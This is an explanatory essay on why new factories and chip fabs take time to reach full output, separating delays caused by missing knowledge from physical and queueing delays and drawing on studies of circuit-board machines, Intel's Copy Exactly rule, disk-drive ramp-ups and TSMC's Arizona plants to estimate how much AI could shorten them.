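# Whether new plants ramp up slowly for want of knowledge or because physical steps take time

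## How a new plant reaches full output, and where the time goes

A factory, refinery or data centre rarely reaches its planned output as soon as construction ends. Its operators still have to test the equipment, start it and fix whatever fails, which can take weeks to years. *Ramp-up* is the period from a plant's first production to its planned output at planned quality. Writers on manufacturing define its start slightly differently. Terwiesch and Bohn (2001), in *Learning and Process Improvement during Production Ramp-Up*, count from the end of development, while Gross and Renner (2010), in *Coordination and Cooperation during Production Ramp-up*, count from the first production run on near-final machinery. Both count until production reaches full scale.

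In 1998 the metallurgist Terry McNulty plotted the output of 41 metallurgical and chemical plants, as a share of design capacity, against the time since commissioning, and drew four typical curves from good to poor. Hatch's *The Ramp up Series Beyond the Curves* (2025) lists what distinguished the plants on each curve. The fast starters used mature technology and had run detailed pilot tests. At the slow plants, engineers did not understand the process chemistry or had put prototype equipment into two or more critical steps. The collection now covers more than 150 projects, and according to Hatch's *Part 5 The ramp up series Beyond the curves* (2026), a quarter of ramp-ups still fail, for much the same reasons as before. Hatch is an engineering firm that sells help with ramp-ups, so it has an interest in the subject, but most of the causes it names are gaps in knowledge or testing, which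 decades of better models and more data have apparently not fixed.

People who forecast AI-driven growth need to know how much of a new plant's *start-up delay* (the time between its physical completion and useful output) would vanish if machines reasoned far better than today's engineers. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates from data on US industry that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. That would be *explosive growth*, meaning growth of the whole economy at roughly ten or more times the rate of recent decades. At that pace, the economy would roughly double during a one-year start-up delay.

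### From commissioning to full output

*Commissioning* means checking, powering up and testing installed equipment before and during first production. In a plant that extracts gold from ore, for instance, electricians test the motors and instrument wiring. Operators then run the machines empty, pump water round the circuit, and finally feed in ore, slowly at first. They test with water first because a water leak does far less harm than a leak of cyanide solution.

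Once real material goes through, the plant runs slowly, stops often, and turns part of what it makes into scrap. *Yield* is the share of units started that come out good. The shortfalls in speed and yield multiply, so a plant that runs at half its planned speed, with a yield of 60% instead of the planned 90%, makes a third of the planned good units. Operators can't simply turn up the speed, because faster production brings more defects, a trade-off that Terwiesch and Bohn examine. In chipmaking, *Accelerated Learning by Experimentation* (Bohn and Lapré, 2011) reports that the yields of new processes sometimes start well below 50% and that a single percentage point is worth millions of dollars a month.

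A new plant's process has usually already worked in a laboratory or pilot plant. In *The Copy-Exactly Ramp-Up Strategy*, Terwiesch and Xu (2004) trace low yield to the gap between the written recipe and what happens on the factory floor. Highly trained people developed the recipe using small batches and sophisticated equipment. The factory has an ordinary workforce, large volumes and machines that often cannot hold the tolerances the recipe requires. Chemical reactions can also behave differently at a larger scale, so making 10 kg of a substance takes more than multiplying the quantities for 10 g by a thousand.

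The size of the gap depends a good deal on the material. Merrow (2024), in *The Successful Management of New Technology Projects*, uses the consultancy Independent Project Analysis's records of nearly 1,300 industrial projects with some new technology. Where plants joined process steps that had each worked elsewhere but never together, start-up took half a month longer per new join, and output in months 7 to 12 was lower by 4.7% of design. Each new step was associated with a loss of about 2.6% in plants handling liquids and gases, and nearly 8% in plants processing uniform solids. Uniform-solids plants with three new steps averaged 65% of planned production in those months, and plants processing ore, municipal waste or other mixed solids with three new steps produced less than half of the plan. These are correlations, but a plausible mechanism is that small-scale tests of solids mislead,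 because a small crusher can break rock into quite different sizes from a large one.

Engineers bring a new plant to full output through repeated *learning cycles*. In each one, they run material, measure it, diagnose a fault, change something and check the result. *Cycle time* is the time one unit or batch takes to pass through the whole process, including waiting. A learning cycle often can't be shorter than the cycle time, because some faults show only in the finished product.

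The number of rounds depends on where the plant starts. Terwiesch and Xu cite a model in which each halving of waste takes roughly the same effort. If that holds, going from 48% scrap to 6% takes three halvings, while a plant that starts at 12% needs only one. Knowledge that improved the first day's scrap rate that much would save two-thirds of the effort. That effort is mostly engineering. *Inside the Learning Curve* (Lapré, 2011) reviews research which found that yield in young chip processes followed the accumulated engineering work and not the number of wafers made, though both counted in mature processes.

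### Three kinds of delay

A delay is *information-limited* if knowing or inferring more would let the people or machines in charge shorten it. One example is the two weeks an engineer spends finding out which of forty valves is sticking.

A delay is *physically bound* if its length depends on how fast matter can move, heat up, react, age or go through a test. For example, concrete needs time to cure, and refinery operators have to raise temperatures gradually to stay within the plant's *safe operating envelope*, the range of temperatures, pressures, flows and rates of change in which a plant can run without damage or danger.

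Other delays are *queue-bound*, meaning that an order or batch waits behind others while nobody works on it. Equipment orders are a common example. A transformer's *lead time*, from order to delivery, is the time the order waits behind other customers' orders plus the time the maker needs to build the transformer.

Wafers can spend longer waiting than being processed, even in a plant that has been running for years. Rahman, McCreadie and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Multi-Criteria Bottleneck Severity Index (DMBSI) for Semiconductor Wafer Manufacturing*, followed 22 batches of wafers, the thin discs on which such factories build many devices at once, through a Seagate plant in the summer of 2025. The average cycle time was 23.4 days. Processing took 20.2% of it, a little under five days, and waiting in racks and queues took 28.8%. They estimate that halving the wait at the worst step would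 cut the average cycle time by 7.2%. The remaining 51% is harder to classify because it combines transport, loading, rework and "holds". Moving a batch takes physical time, but a batch on hold is often waiting for somebody to decide what to do with it. These figures come from normal production, not ramp-up, though the same queues would delay the test wafers from which engineers learn.

A single wait can belong to all three kinds, and which label fits depends on what one is prepared to change. Bohn and Lapré describe a suspected fault in layer 10 of a chip with 30 layers, on a line where each layer takes two days on average. Testing a remedy on finished chips takes 42 days, because the wafers have to go through all the remaining steps. Part of that time is physical, since coating, etching and heating take hours however much the engineers know. Part is queueing, and a factory can roughly halve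 the length of an experiment by sending experimental batches to the front of every queue, though this slows normal production. Most of the 42 days is also due to a lack of information. If engineers understand the fault well enough to measure the remedy's effect on layer 10 itself, and are confident that later layers will not interfere, they can test it in a few days without processing the other 20 layers.

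### Faster diagnosis and fewer cycles

Better knowledge can shorten the diagnosis within each learning cycle or reduce the number of cycles. Software that analyzes a week of sensor data in a minute shortens diagnosis, but the next batch still has to go through the line. An engineer who picks the right fix on the first attempt, or foresees the fault at the design stage, saves whole cycles, including their machine time and queues. *SPICE-Q and Large-Scale Quantum Chip Production* (2026) treats the time to a finished quantum-chip design as proportional to the number of fabrication rounds multiplied by the length of a round, and proposes using simulation to reduce the number of rounds.

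One reason to doubt that thinking alone can bring the number of runs very low is that yield data are noisy. A change that seems to raise yield may only have coincided with a good batch. Bohn (1995), in *Noise and Learning in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, used yield data from five chip factories to simulate identical experiments in each, and found high noise in all but the best of them. Better statistical methods will get more out of such data, but sometimes another run is necessary.

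Explanations can also be wrong in ways that people discover only by trying them in the factory. Lapré recounts a study of a plant making steel cord for tyres. Improvement projects that produced both an explanation and a method proven on the line made waste fall faster, while those that produced only an explanation made it fall more slowly. Many of the unproven explanations had come from experts in the central research department. A much better reasoner might make fewer such mistakes, but it is hard to estimate how many fewer from a study of human experts at one factory.

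How long it takes to get missing information depends partly on whether anyone already has it. Merrow describes a project to turn wind power into hydrogen and then into a chemical that carries it. The designers did not know whether the chemical plant could reduce its output quickly when the wind dropped. The data existed, but the team did not have them, and this delayed the definition of the project by more than six months. An AI system with the right documents could presumably have found the answer in an afternoon. Where nobody has the data, a company may have to build a pilot plant, so getting the information takes physical work. In Merrow's figures for chemical processes, this took 29 months on average from scoping to start-up, and the pilot plants delivered the essential data only 70% of the time.

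### Adding up the weeks

A simple formula puts these pieces together:

total time = fixed physical steps + number of successive cycles × (physical time per cycle + diagnosis time per cycle)

Time spent in queues counts as physical time here. A chip factory could have 50 experiments in progress at once, as Bohn and Lapré note, but only successive experiments, those that must wait for an earlier result, add to the total.

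A hypothetical plant has 26 weeks of fixed steps, such as curing, drying and endurance tests. It also needs 12 successive learning cycles, each with 3 weeks of physical steps and 3 weeks of diagnosis. The total is 26 + 12 × (3 + 3) = 98 weeks. The table adds one improvement at a time. *Compression* is the factor by which a duration shortens, so threefold compression turns three months into one.

| Invented example | Cycles | Physical weeks per cycle | Diagnosis weeks per cycle | Total weeks | Compression |
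|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 12 | 3 | 3 | 98 | 1.0 |
| Instant diagnosis | 12 | 3 | 0 | 62 | 1.6 |
| Half as many cycles as well | 6 | 3 | 0 | 44 | 2.2 |
| Queues removed as well | 6 | 1 | 0 | 32 | 3.1 |

A system that only analyses results can at best make diagnosis instant, which leaves nearly two-thirds of the time in place. Halving the number of cycles without speeding up diagnosis would have saved the same 36 weeks, because each cycle avoided saves physical time as well as diagnosis time. The last row also depends on eliminating queues, which took up two of the three physical weeks in each cycle. This may require spare machines or priority over paying customers, rather than insight into faults. Of the 32 weeks that remain, 26 are fixed steps, so changes to the learning cycles alone cannot shorten the total by more than a factor of 98/26, or about 3.8.

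That ceiling is a case of Amdahl's law. The computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 how little a program gains from extra processors if part of it has to run in sequence. If a share *p* of the original time becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays as it was, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Diagnosis takes 36 of the invented plant's 98 weeks, so *p* is about 0.37. Making diagnosis ten times faster speeds up the whole process by a factor of 1.49, and making it a million times faster raises that factor only to 1.58. After the first tenfold gain, better diagnosis saves very little more time unless it also reduces the number of cycles.

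Vendors' speedup figures for single tasks need the same treatment. Synopsys, which makes chip-design software, reported up to fiftyfold acceleration in one design workflow, but Wang (2026), in *Between Spark and Silicon*, cautions that such figures do not mean chips are delivered correspondingly faster. Wang adds that the real gain could be smaller than Amdahl's law allows, because the law assumes that the rest of the work takes as long as before. AI agents can propose design changes faster than test software and engineers can check them, and fewer changes may then get through than before. In a ramp-up, proposed experiments could similarly pile up in front of the same few machines, increasing the physical time per cycle as diagnosis time falls.

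## Two new circuit-board machines: which failures could have been foreseen

The number of learning cycles AI could save by foreseeing faults at the design stage depends on how many faults can be foreseen. In *How "Learning by Doing" is Done*, von Hippel and Tyre (1995) examined the problems that arose with two new machines in a computer manufacturer's factories and asked whether the designers could have foreseen each one.

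Both machines automated the job of attaching chips to circuit boards. A dot of solder paste, with the consistency of toothpaste, goes on the board wherever a chip's leg has to connect. The *solder paste profiler* scans the board with a laser and checks the position, amount and shape of each dot. The *component placer*, a robot arm with a camera, then sets each chip down so that every leg rests on a dot. An oven melts the paste, which hardens into joints as the board cools. Small errors mattered because some dots were no bigger than a full stop and sat 25 thousandths of an inch (0.6 mm) apart.

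Separate groups in the company designed the two machines, which went first to different factories. When the research began, the first profiler had been in service for 18 months and the first placer for two years.

### Twenty-seven problems

For *The Situated Nature of Adaptive Learning in Organizations*, Tyre and von Hippel (1997) collected problems by interviewing the technician who ran each machine and the engineer mainly responsible for designing and debugging it, separately and then together. The first interviews took three to six hours and happened on site, where people could check logbooks and demonstrate what had gone wrong. They counted a problem if it appeared after installation, was serious enough to deserve repair and had a known cause by the time of the study. Of the 27 problems, 12 affected the profiler and 15 affected the placer.

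Five of the 27 failures were expected. For example, the developers had not managed to make the placer handle every board without extra setup, and had agreed with the users to deal with this after installation. The other 22 surprised both users and developers. The placer, for instance, could not pick up parts with tilted heat sinks, because its developers did not know such parts existed.

Because the cause of each problem was known, von Hippel and Tyre could work out what information would have prevented it and where that information was while the engineers were designing the machine.

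| Where the needed information was | Profiler | Placer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the factory, but the designers lacked it | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| In the designers' hands, but they did not use it | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Nowhere yet: the machine's users created it later | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Nowhere yet: engineers on other production steps created it later | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| All surprises | 9 | 13 | 22 |

For 15 of the 22 surprises (68%), the information existed in time. That share is probably somewhat too high, because the count leaves out faults the engineers still couldn't explain, which may well have been harder to foresee, and because clues look more obvious once the cause is known. The sample is also small, comes from one company and relies largely on memory. Even if the 22 problems were a random sample, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 47% to 84%. Nobody seems to have repeated the study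 on other factory machines. The study counts problems rather than lost days, so the share of delay that better foresight would have removed could be quite different.

### What the designers missed

The placer's camera has to detect metal patterns against the board's own colour. It worked in the laboratory but sometimes failed in the factory, and engineers who came to investigate found that it failed on light yellow boards. The factory staff had always known that board colours varied. But the sample boards they sent the designers early in the project all happened to be green, and nobody on either side thought to mention colour.

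In another case, the designers knew that the placer would press chips onto solder paste, but they used adhesive tape in their laboratory because working with solder would have required them to follow costly rules on hazardous materials. In the factory, chips slid sideways as the robot arm pressed them down. The dabs of paste were mound-shaped and firm enough to push a chip aside if its legs landed on the slopes instead of the tops.

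The solder-mask problem did not exist when the profiler was designed. Some months after the profiler was installed, engineers working on another production step slightly thinned the solder mask, the plastic film on top of the boards, so that flux would go on more evenly. The profiler's measurements suddenly became unreliable. It located the board's surface by reflecting a laser off it. With the thinner film, more of the light passed through and bounced off metal inside the board, so the machine sometimes measured from the wrong layer.

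More often the new information came from the machine's users. Operators typed in coordinates for each part on a new board, and everyone had assumed they would retype them to correct a position. Corrections turned out to be frequent, and the operators discovered a command several layers down in a menu that moved a part by a set amount. They then asked the developers for an easier way to reach it. This is closer to a request for improvement than to a breakdown. It also fits von Hippel and von Krogh's proposal that people often discover a need and a solution together, since the operators asked for a convenient command only after they had found an inconvenient one.

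Factory staff were the first to notice each of the 22 surprises, through what von Hippel and Tyre call *interference finding*. This means bringing two complicated things into contact, here a machine and a factory, so that any mismatch produces an obvious symptom that people can trace to its cause. In an example they take from the design theorist Christopher Alexander, an engineer who wants to make a metal face flat rubs it against a flat, inked steel block. The ink marks the high spots, so nobody has to predict where they are. In a factory, mismatches show up as poor performance.

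Most of the mismatches that existed from the start came to light within a month of installation, so diagnosing and fixing them probably accounted for much of the delay they caused.

### Does learning require doing?

Von Hippel and Tyre give two reasons why designers fail to foresee failures even when the facts are available. The first is that a circuit board has many attributes, such as size, weight, chemical composition, resonant frequency and colour, and the trouble came from one particular shade of yellow. The second is that a fact's relevance depends on the design. Board colour did not matter until the engineers chose a vision system, and yellow did not matter until they chose a camera and lighting that could not pick out the metal against it. Engineers revise such choices throughout development, so the facts that matter keep changing.

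This makes it expensive to bring the right facts to the designers. Von Hippel (1994), in *"Sticky Information" and the Locus of Problem Solving*, calls information "sticky" if it costs a lot to move it to the people who need it in a form they can use. Any single fact about a factory may cost little to send, but designers who want to avoid every failure have to ask for a huge number of facts because they don't know beforehand which ones will matter. A scientist quoted in the paper makes a similar point about copying a gravity-wave detector. A technician may always weigh down the glued sensors with a copy of a physics journal, and that could affect whether the copied detector works, but nobody may think to mention it.

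The search grows quickly as more attributes have to be considered together. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 attributes of a machine and its surroundings might matter. They form 4,950 pairs and about 3.9 million sets of four. The slipping chips involved at least four attributes at once (the shape of the dab, its firmness, where the leg landed and how the arm pressed). No team of engineers can discuss that many combinations. Software can check them, but if it flags one in a thousand, somebody still has to deal with nearly 4,000 warnings.

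Software developers face the same difficulty. Gazzola, Mariani and colleagues (2017), in *An Exploratory Study of Field Failures*, examined 119 bug reports from users of three families of programs and judged 83 of the faults (70%) inherently hard to catch before release. The most common reason was that there were too many combinations to test. One fault in the office suite OpenOffice appeared only when a user changed Verdana text containing brackets to bold italics. Only two faults depended on conditions that the developers could not have created beforehand, because they involved plugins that did not exist yet. The 70% that were hard to catch is compatible with the 68% for which the information was available, because a fault can take a great deal of work to find even when every fact needed to predict it is on file.

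Von Hippel and Tyre therefore treat learning by doing as the default. Designers can anticipate failures by simulating the factory more completely, drawing fault trees (diagrams that trace a failure back to its possible causes), hiring people who have seen similar machines fail, or building in safety margins. These methods cost money, so designers use them where failure is very expensive, as in nuclear power plants. For most factory machines, it has been cheaper to install them and see what fails. AI changes this trade-off by making it much cheaper to anticipate failures.

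### What AI could have caught

If the designers had had an AI system that could ask every question and simulate every interaction, the five surprises that arose only because they lacked a fact would probably have been the easiest to prevent. Interviewees said the factory could easily have supplied the information if asked. An AI system can ask thousands of questions, and it could find many of the answers in purchase records, drawings and photographs without involving the factory staff. Requesting pictures of every type of board in use would have revealed the yellow ones. But some facts are not in any record, so a person or a robot would have to go and look.

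In the ten cases where the designers had the information, they still needed to see that it was relevant. For example, they had to realise that tape and paste behave differently under a chip's legs. A system told to list every difference between the laboratory and the factory would very likely have put that one near the top. Predicting how far the chips would slide is harder, because it requires measuring how firm the paste is and how far off-centre the legs tend to land. Without those measurements, the best advice would have been to test the placer with real paste before shipping it.

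That test is still physical work, but a fault that engineers find during development may delay nothing else, while the same fault in the factory can hold up production. Thomke and Fujimoto (1998), in *Shortening Product Development Time through 'Front-Loading' Problem-Solving*, recommend solving problems earlier in general, by transferring knowledge between projects more effectively and using technologies that reveal problems sooner. A later article, *The effect of "front-loading" problem-solving on product development performance*, reports that Toyota moved problem-solving to earlier stages in this way. It recommends combining fast computer simulation with late-stage prototypes, which are usually more faithful to the real product.

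Engineers already use language models to list possible failures. In a standard method called failure mode and effects analysis, they write down how each part could fail and what would follow. The review *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) describes work in which ChatGPT named failures of products such as electric scooters and car seats, including some that human analysts had missed. In a related kind of safety analysis, according to *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), the model supplies breadth and recall while the engineer supplies judgement. A broader list of possible failures would have helped the placer's designers a good deal, but they would still have needed judgement to decide which warnings to test by experiment.

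Design changes are a much smaller obstacle for software than for people. It is impractical for a human team to redo its whole analysis whenever someone picks a different camera, but a program can do so overnight.

Designers can also protect a machine without predicting each failure. Whitney (2007), in *Combating System-Level Quality Problems in Complex Product Development*, interviewed the software-safety researcher Nancy Leveson, who argues that complex systems can fail in too many ways for anyone to list. Leveson would have designers identify the dangerous outcomes and make the system prevent them, whatever the cause. On the placer, this could mean a camera that measures contrast and adjusts the lighting when the metal patterns become faint. Such a camera might have worked on yellow boards even if nobody had foreseen them.

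Simulation has firmer limits, which depend on how well people understand the process. An engineer from Pratt & Whitney told Whitney that simulations predict a jet engine's fuel consumption to within about 2%, which is too rough to show whether the engine will meet its contract. Testing components separately doesn't settle this either, because they affect one another so strongly. Engineers have to test the complete engine, and they use the results to improve the simulations for the next one.

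Pisano (1994), in *Knowledge, Integration, and the Locus of Learning*, found a similar dependence on theory across 23 projects to develop drug-manufacturing processes. For conventional chemical drugs, where the theory was strong, companies that emphasized laboratory experiments more developed their processes faster. For biotech drugs, where making the product was still partly an art, more laboratory work did not seem to save time. A better reasoner could extract more theory from the same data, which would improve simulations of processes such as chip etching, but it could not predict results that depend on a property nobody had measured.

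Much of the gain may come from using software to follow a checklist every time, which is less demanding. Whitney reports that the most common cause of "design escapes" (faults that slip through the design stage) at Pratt & Whitney was failure to follow existing procedures.

This suggests that a strong AI system would have caught most of the 15 surprises for which the information existed, though some only by asking for extra tests. Catching all 15 would still have left 12 of the 27 problems. Five of those were the problems people knew about before installation, and better engineering might have solved some of them in time.

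### Problems that arise only in use

In the remaining seven cases, the information did not exist until people in the factory created it. Von Hippel and Tyre contrast this with the first supersonic plane, whose engineers did not know what stresses it would meet but knew that the physics would not change while they worked. People in a factory solve problems of their own and change things as they go, so a machine's designer is very unlikely to guess what they will want or do next.

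This is a good argument about what designers can know in advance, but a problem nobody could foresee at the design stage may become foreseeable later. When the engineers decided to thin the solder mask, the profiler was already in the factory and how its laser worked was known. A system that checked every proposed change against every machine on the line could have warned them beforehand. The operators' frequent corrections may also have been partly predictable if anyone had compared the placer's accuracy with the boards' tolerances.

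An AI system that ran the whole factory would also have to predict the actions of fewer people solving problems independently, since it would make many of the changes itself. But it might make changes far more often than people do, and each one could create a new mismatch. Either way, these seven problems probably matter less to ramp-up than their number suggests, because the solder-mask problem came months after installation, and improvements that grew out of users' experience generally came after the first wave of faults.

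### Why the engineers had to go and look

Some faults will not be foreseen, and somebody then has to find the cause. For the 27 problems, Tyre and von Hippel counted 61 moves between the factory and the development laboratory, or 2.3 per problem. Each move took two to three hours of driving. Engineers went to observe or test something on 87% of the visits, and real joint discussion with operators or colleagues took place on only the other 13%. Engineers could understand the nature of a problem without seeing anything for themselves in only two of the 27 cases.

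In another case, users complained that the placer was "drifting", so that chips landed further and further from their targets. After discussing this with them by telephone, the engineer concluded that they must be programming the machine wrongly, which they denied. The engineer then visited the factory and saw at once that two screws on the camera head had come loose. As the engineer put it, "The problem is not whether the data exists, but what constitutes data". The users could have checked the screws at any time but had no reason to think they mattered, and the engineer, who had sealed them with glue, had no reason to ask.

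Almost all of this delay came from a lack of information, and today's technology could remove much of it. *Industrial Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, describes software agents that trace faults from vibration, sound, infrared images and machine logs. It also describes robots and drones that patrol substations and chemical plants to read meters and spot leaks. A system that compared close-up images of the placer with its design drawings could plausibly have found the loose screws on the day of the first complaint.

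Eliminating the trips alone would save little time. The 61 trips between factory and laboratory took two to three hours each, for a total of 120 to 180 hours of driving, or less than a working day per problem. Fewer rounds of testing would probably save more. When the profiler developed a drift of its own, the engineer made seven of these trips. She tested the machine, took the results to outside experts, and returned with a new test routine. She suspected a worn coupling inside the machine only after studying the results of that routine.

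A better diagnostician might have suspected wear on the first day. Someone would still have had to take the machine apart to confirm it, then make and fit a stronger coupling. After that, the users had to run the profiler for a while to see whether the drift came back.

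## Moving a working process to a second factory: disk drives, Intel and TSMC in Arizona

Nobody had used the two circuit-board machines before, so their faults were new to everyone. A company that builds a second factory for a process it already runs well has already seen most of that process's faults. If missing knowledge were the only reason for slow ramp-ups, the second factory should reach nearly full yield as soon as its machines are running. Any further delay must come from physical steps, queues, or knowledge that the first factory has and the second still lacks.

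In chipmaking, much of the knowledge behind a process can fail to transfer to a second factory. Appleyard, Hatch and Mowery (1996), in *Managing the Development and Transfer of Process Technologies*, write that many process steps depend on art and know-how, which makes them hard to repeat on other machines or at another site. They consider moving a mature process between two of a company's factories at least as complicated as introducing a new one.

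### Disk drives and the price of an experiment

In *International product transfer and production ramp-up*, Bohn, Chea and Terwiesch (2001) followed a hard disk drive from its development in the United States to an offshore factory. They recorded how several measures of the factory's performance changed as output rose. They write that high-tech companies had begun to worry less about how soon a product first reaches the market and more about how soon they can make it in volume.

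Part of the reason is that yield is worth so much during a ramp-up, when the factory can sell every good drive it makes. *The Economics of Yield-Driven Processes* (Bohn and Terwiesch, 1999) uses examples from disk-drive manufacturing to calculate that three more percentage points of yield can add about 6% to gross revenue and 17% to contribution (roughly, revenue minus the costs that vary with output). Eight more points can outweigh a wage rise of $20 an hour. A company that moves production abroad for cheap labour can therefore lose the whole saving if yield falls in the move.

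Engineers have to run experiments to raise the yield, and these take up machines that could be making drives for sale. Terwiesch and Bohn model this choice as a dynamic program, a method for finding the best sequence of decisions when each one affects the later ones. Prices are high early in a ramp-up, so each drive given up for an experiment then costs more in lost sales. But a lesson learned early is also worth more than the same lesson learned later, because it raises the yield for the rest of the product's life.

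Suppose a line can process 1,000 drives a week, and half of them come out good. If engineers use a tenth of the line for a week-long experiment, the factory loses 50 good drives. If the experiment raises the yield by one percentage point, the line makes 10 more good drives in every later week and recovers the loss after five weeks. On a product that sells for 40 weeks, an experiment in the first week loses 50 drives and gains 390, so it is worth doing even if early drives sell for twice the later price. With three weeks left, the same experiment gains only 30 drives and isn't worth doing.

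A well-copied factory that starts with a yield of 90% gives up 90 good drives to run the experiment, instead of 50, and has fewer faults left to find. It can use nearly all its capacity for output from the start. At a factory with a low yield, better reasoning would help mainly by identifying more informative experiments, so that the factory gives up fewer drives for each point of yield it gains. Some of the slowness of a ramp-up is thus an investment, which managers can misjudge. Terwiesch and Bohn also examine what happens when managers misunderstand where learning comes from. A manager who believed that yield rises with volume alone would presumably run too few experiments.

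### Intel's Copy Exactly rule

Until about 1990, Intel let its engineers improve a chip process while they were moving it to a new factory. Companies train and reward engineers for making improvements, and the new factory had to requalify its chips anyway, so the move seemed a good time for changes. But in the review *Achieving high microprocessor manufacturing output*, Intel engineer Gasser (1998) concludes from one such transfer that uncontrolled changes can limit output. By Intel's own account, two factories that altered the process and equipment needed several months of task-force work to catch up with the first, which had moved further ahead in the meantime. In the next generation of chips, a reliability fault delayed a new factory's start by three months, and the factory took about a year to reach equal yields.

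Around 1991, Intel introduced a rule called Copy Exactly. Its engineers have to copy everything that might affect the process, down to the diameter of the pipes and the number of bends in them. They may depart from the original only if an exact copy is physically impossible, as with the mains voltage in Europe, or if a change brings an overwhelming competitive advantage. In one case, a detail as small as the length of a hose that cooled an electrode had a catastrophic effect on the process.

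The engineers then compare the old and new lines at four levels: inputs such as gas flows and temperatures, the result of each process step, small test structures on the wafer, and finished chips. If they find a mismatch, they have to trace its cause. They are not allowed to compensate by adjusting another setting, because that could upset something that nobody measures.

The first two factories to use the full method matched the yield of the development line. A few years later, Intel's new factories routinely did so from the first test wafer. Copying also made the remaining faults easier to find. When the fine metal lines on some chips proved defective, engineers only had to check the few known exceptions to copying and look for copying errors. They found two possible causes, and within a week a simple experiment showed that someone had made a typing error when entering a recipe. Intel's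 engineers thought the old approach would have taken many weeks.

This is good evidence that a lack of information caused most of the year of catching up, since Intel eliminated that year without having to run any machine faster. But Intel was describing its own method, and this wasn't a controlled experiment, since the company also changed how it managed its factories at the same time. A factory that matched the development line also hadn't necessarily reached its final yield, because the development line was still improving. All the sites then had to keep learning, though they could share the work and adopt each improvement together.

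Intel removed a delay caused by missing information without obtaining most of that information. Its engineers copied every hose, so they never had to find out which hose lengths mattered. The designers von Hippel and Tyre studied would have had to search through thousands of facts for the few that were relevant.

Evidence from other companies points the same way. Using data from a worldwide University of California, Berkeley, survey of chip factories, Appleyard and colleagues report that new processes improved more successfully where the development line and the factory had identical equipment, and also where the two shared a site.

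Appleyard and colleagues compared eight processes for making one type of memory chip, assuming that each wafer cost the same to process. A chip cost about $15 on average before counting rejects. At one factory, each good chip initially cost up to $1,466 more than at the best factory, which implies a yield of about 1%. The cost differences between producers narrowed over time but had not disappeared after three years. Engineers at a lagging factory could in theory have learned what the leaders knew, but the leaders were competitors, and their know-how spread slowly, through channels such as technical journals and people changing jobs.

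### When it pays to freeze a process

A drawback of copying was that Intel had to equip new factories with the same models of machine as its development line, even if better ones had come out since. Terwiesch and Xu quote a marketing director at an equipment supplier who complained that Intel used some of the oldest equipment in the business. Suppliers have an interest in selling newer machines, but most of Intel's competitors also preferred to change their processes more aggressively during ramp-up.

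Terwiesch and Xu's model shows when each approach earns more. It has two quantities that build up over time. One is *knowledge*, meaning how well the factory can carry out its current recipe, which determines the yield. The other is the total amount of *process change*, which lowers the cost of making each unit, good or bad. Knowledge grows with learning effort, and every change makes part of it obsolete:

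growth of knowledge = α × learning effort − β × rate of process change

Here α measures how easily the factory learns, and β measures how much a change disrupts it. Terwiesch and Xu compare changing the recipe to a pianist switching to a harder piece, which sounds worse until the pianist has practised it.

The model assumes that each extra unit of knowledge raises the yield by less than the one before, and that each further unit of process change saves less money. Learning and change both become more expensive per unit the faster the company pursues them. The company has one factory and a product with a fixed lifetime, faces no random events, and chooses its output, learning effort and rate of change to maximise total profit. Under these assumptions, the company should change the process only if

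future cost savings from a small change > β × future value of the knowledge lost + cost of making the change

Whether a process change makes money depends on the yield. In Terwiesch and Xu's main example, the first unit of change saves 2 units of money per period but destroys 1.5 units of knowledge. At a yield of 10%, that knowledge would have brought in about 3.4 per period, so the change loses money at first. At a yield of 50%, it would have brought in only about 1.9, less than the change saves. The company has to add up the savings and the lost income over the rest of the product's life. Since it expects the yield to rise, it should start making changes somewhat before the two are equal in a single period.

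When Terwiesch and Xu assume an initial yield of about 10%, the best policy is to make no changes for the first 20% of the product's life. When they assume an initial yield of about a third, the rate of change rises for the first 30% of the product's life and then falls. Towards the end, the company stops making changes because too little time is left to recover their cost.

Freezing the process makes most sense when the factory starts with little knowledge, learning is hard and small changes do a lot of damage. It also makes more sense when the product's life is short or demand is rising steeply, because a few weeks of low yield then cost a larger share of the product's total sales. A company that already understands its process well and expects to sell the product for years does better by improving the process early.

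Identical factories can share improvements, an advantage of copying that the model leaves out. The model also treats the damage done by a change as fixed, but the damage depends on how well engineers can predict the change's effects. A system that could predict that a shorter hose would ruin the process, and that a new pump would not, would in effect lower β, and the optimal amount of process change in the model would rise. AI might therefore make exact copying less necessary and allow new factories to use newer machines. It would save less time in transfers that already match the original's yield from the first wafer.

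### TSMC's first factory in Arizona

In 2020 TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips designed by other firms, chose Phoenix, Arizona, for its first advanced factory in the United States. TSMC (2022), in *TSMC Announces Updates for TSMC Arizona*, said the factory would begin production in 2024 using a process called N4, which the company already used for mass production in Taiwan.

TSMC's main trouble in Arizona came before the factory processed any wafers. In July 2023, the company postponed production to 2025, saying it could not find enough workers skilled at installing equipment in a chip factory. It sent experienced technicians from Taiwan to train local ones. In April 2024, the factory started processing engineering wafers, which are used to test a line before it makes chips for sale. High-volume production began in the fourth quarter of that year, according to SemiWiki's copy of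 TSMC's January 2026 earnings call. That was ahead of the revised schedule and just in time for the earlier one.

TSMC therefore took nearly four years to get from choosing the site to the first wafers, and another six to eight months to reach volume production. It announced no serious setback during those last months. The city government's page *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* describes the factory's yields as comparable to those in Taiwan. TSMC does not publish the figures, and both it and the city want the project to look good. But customers seem satisfied. Apple expects more than 100 million chips from the factory in 2026, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026).

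TSMC's later Arizona factories have progressed unevenly. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, July 2026) includes dates for moving equipment into the second and third factories. The table shows where the factories stood in early December 2026.

| Arizona factory | Process | Construction | Equipment arrives | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | N4 | Complete | Installed | Since late 2024 |
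| Second | 3 nm | Structure complete in 2025 | From late 2026 | Target: third quarter of 2027 |
| Third | N2 and A16 | Began in 2025 | Planned for September 2027 | Target: by 2030 |
| Fourth | Not stated | Site preparation under way by July 2026 | No date | No date |
| Fifth | Not stated | Began on 4 December 2026 | No date | No date |

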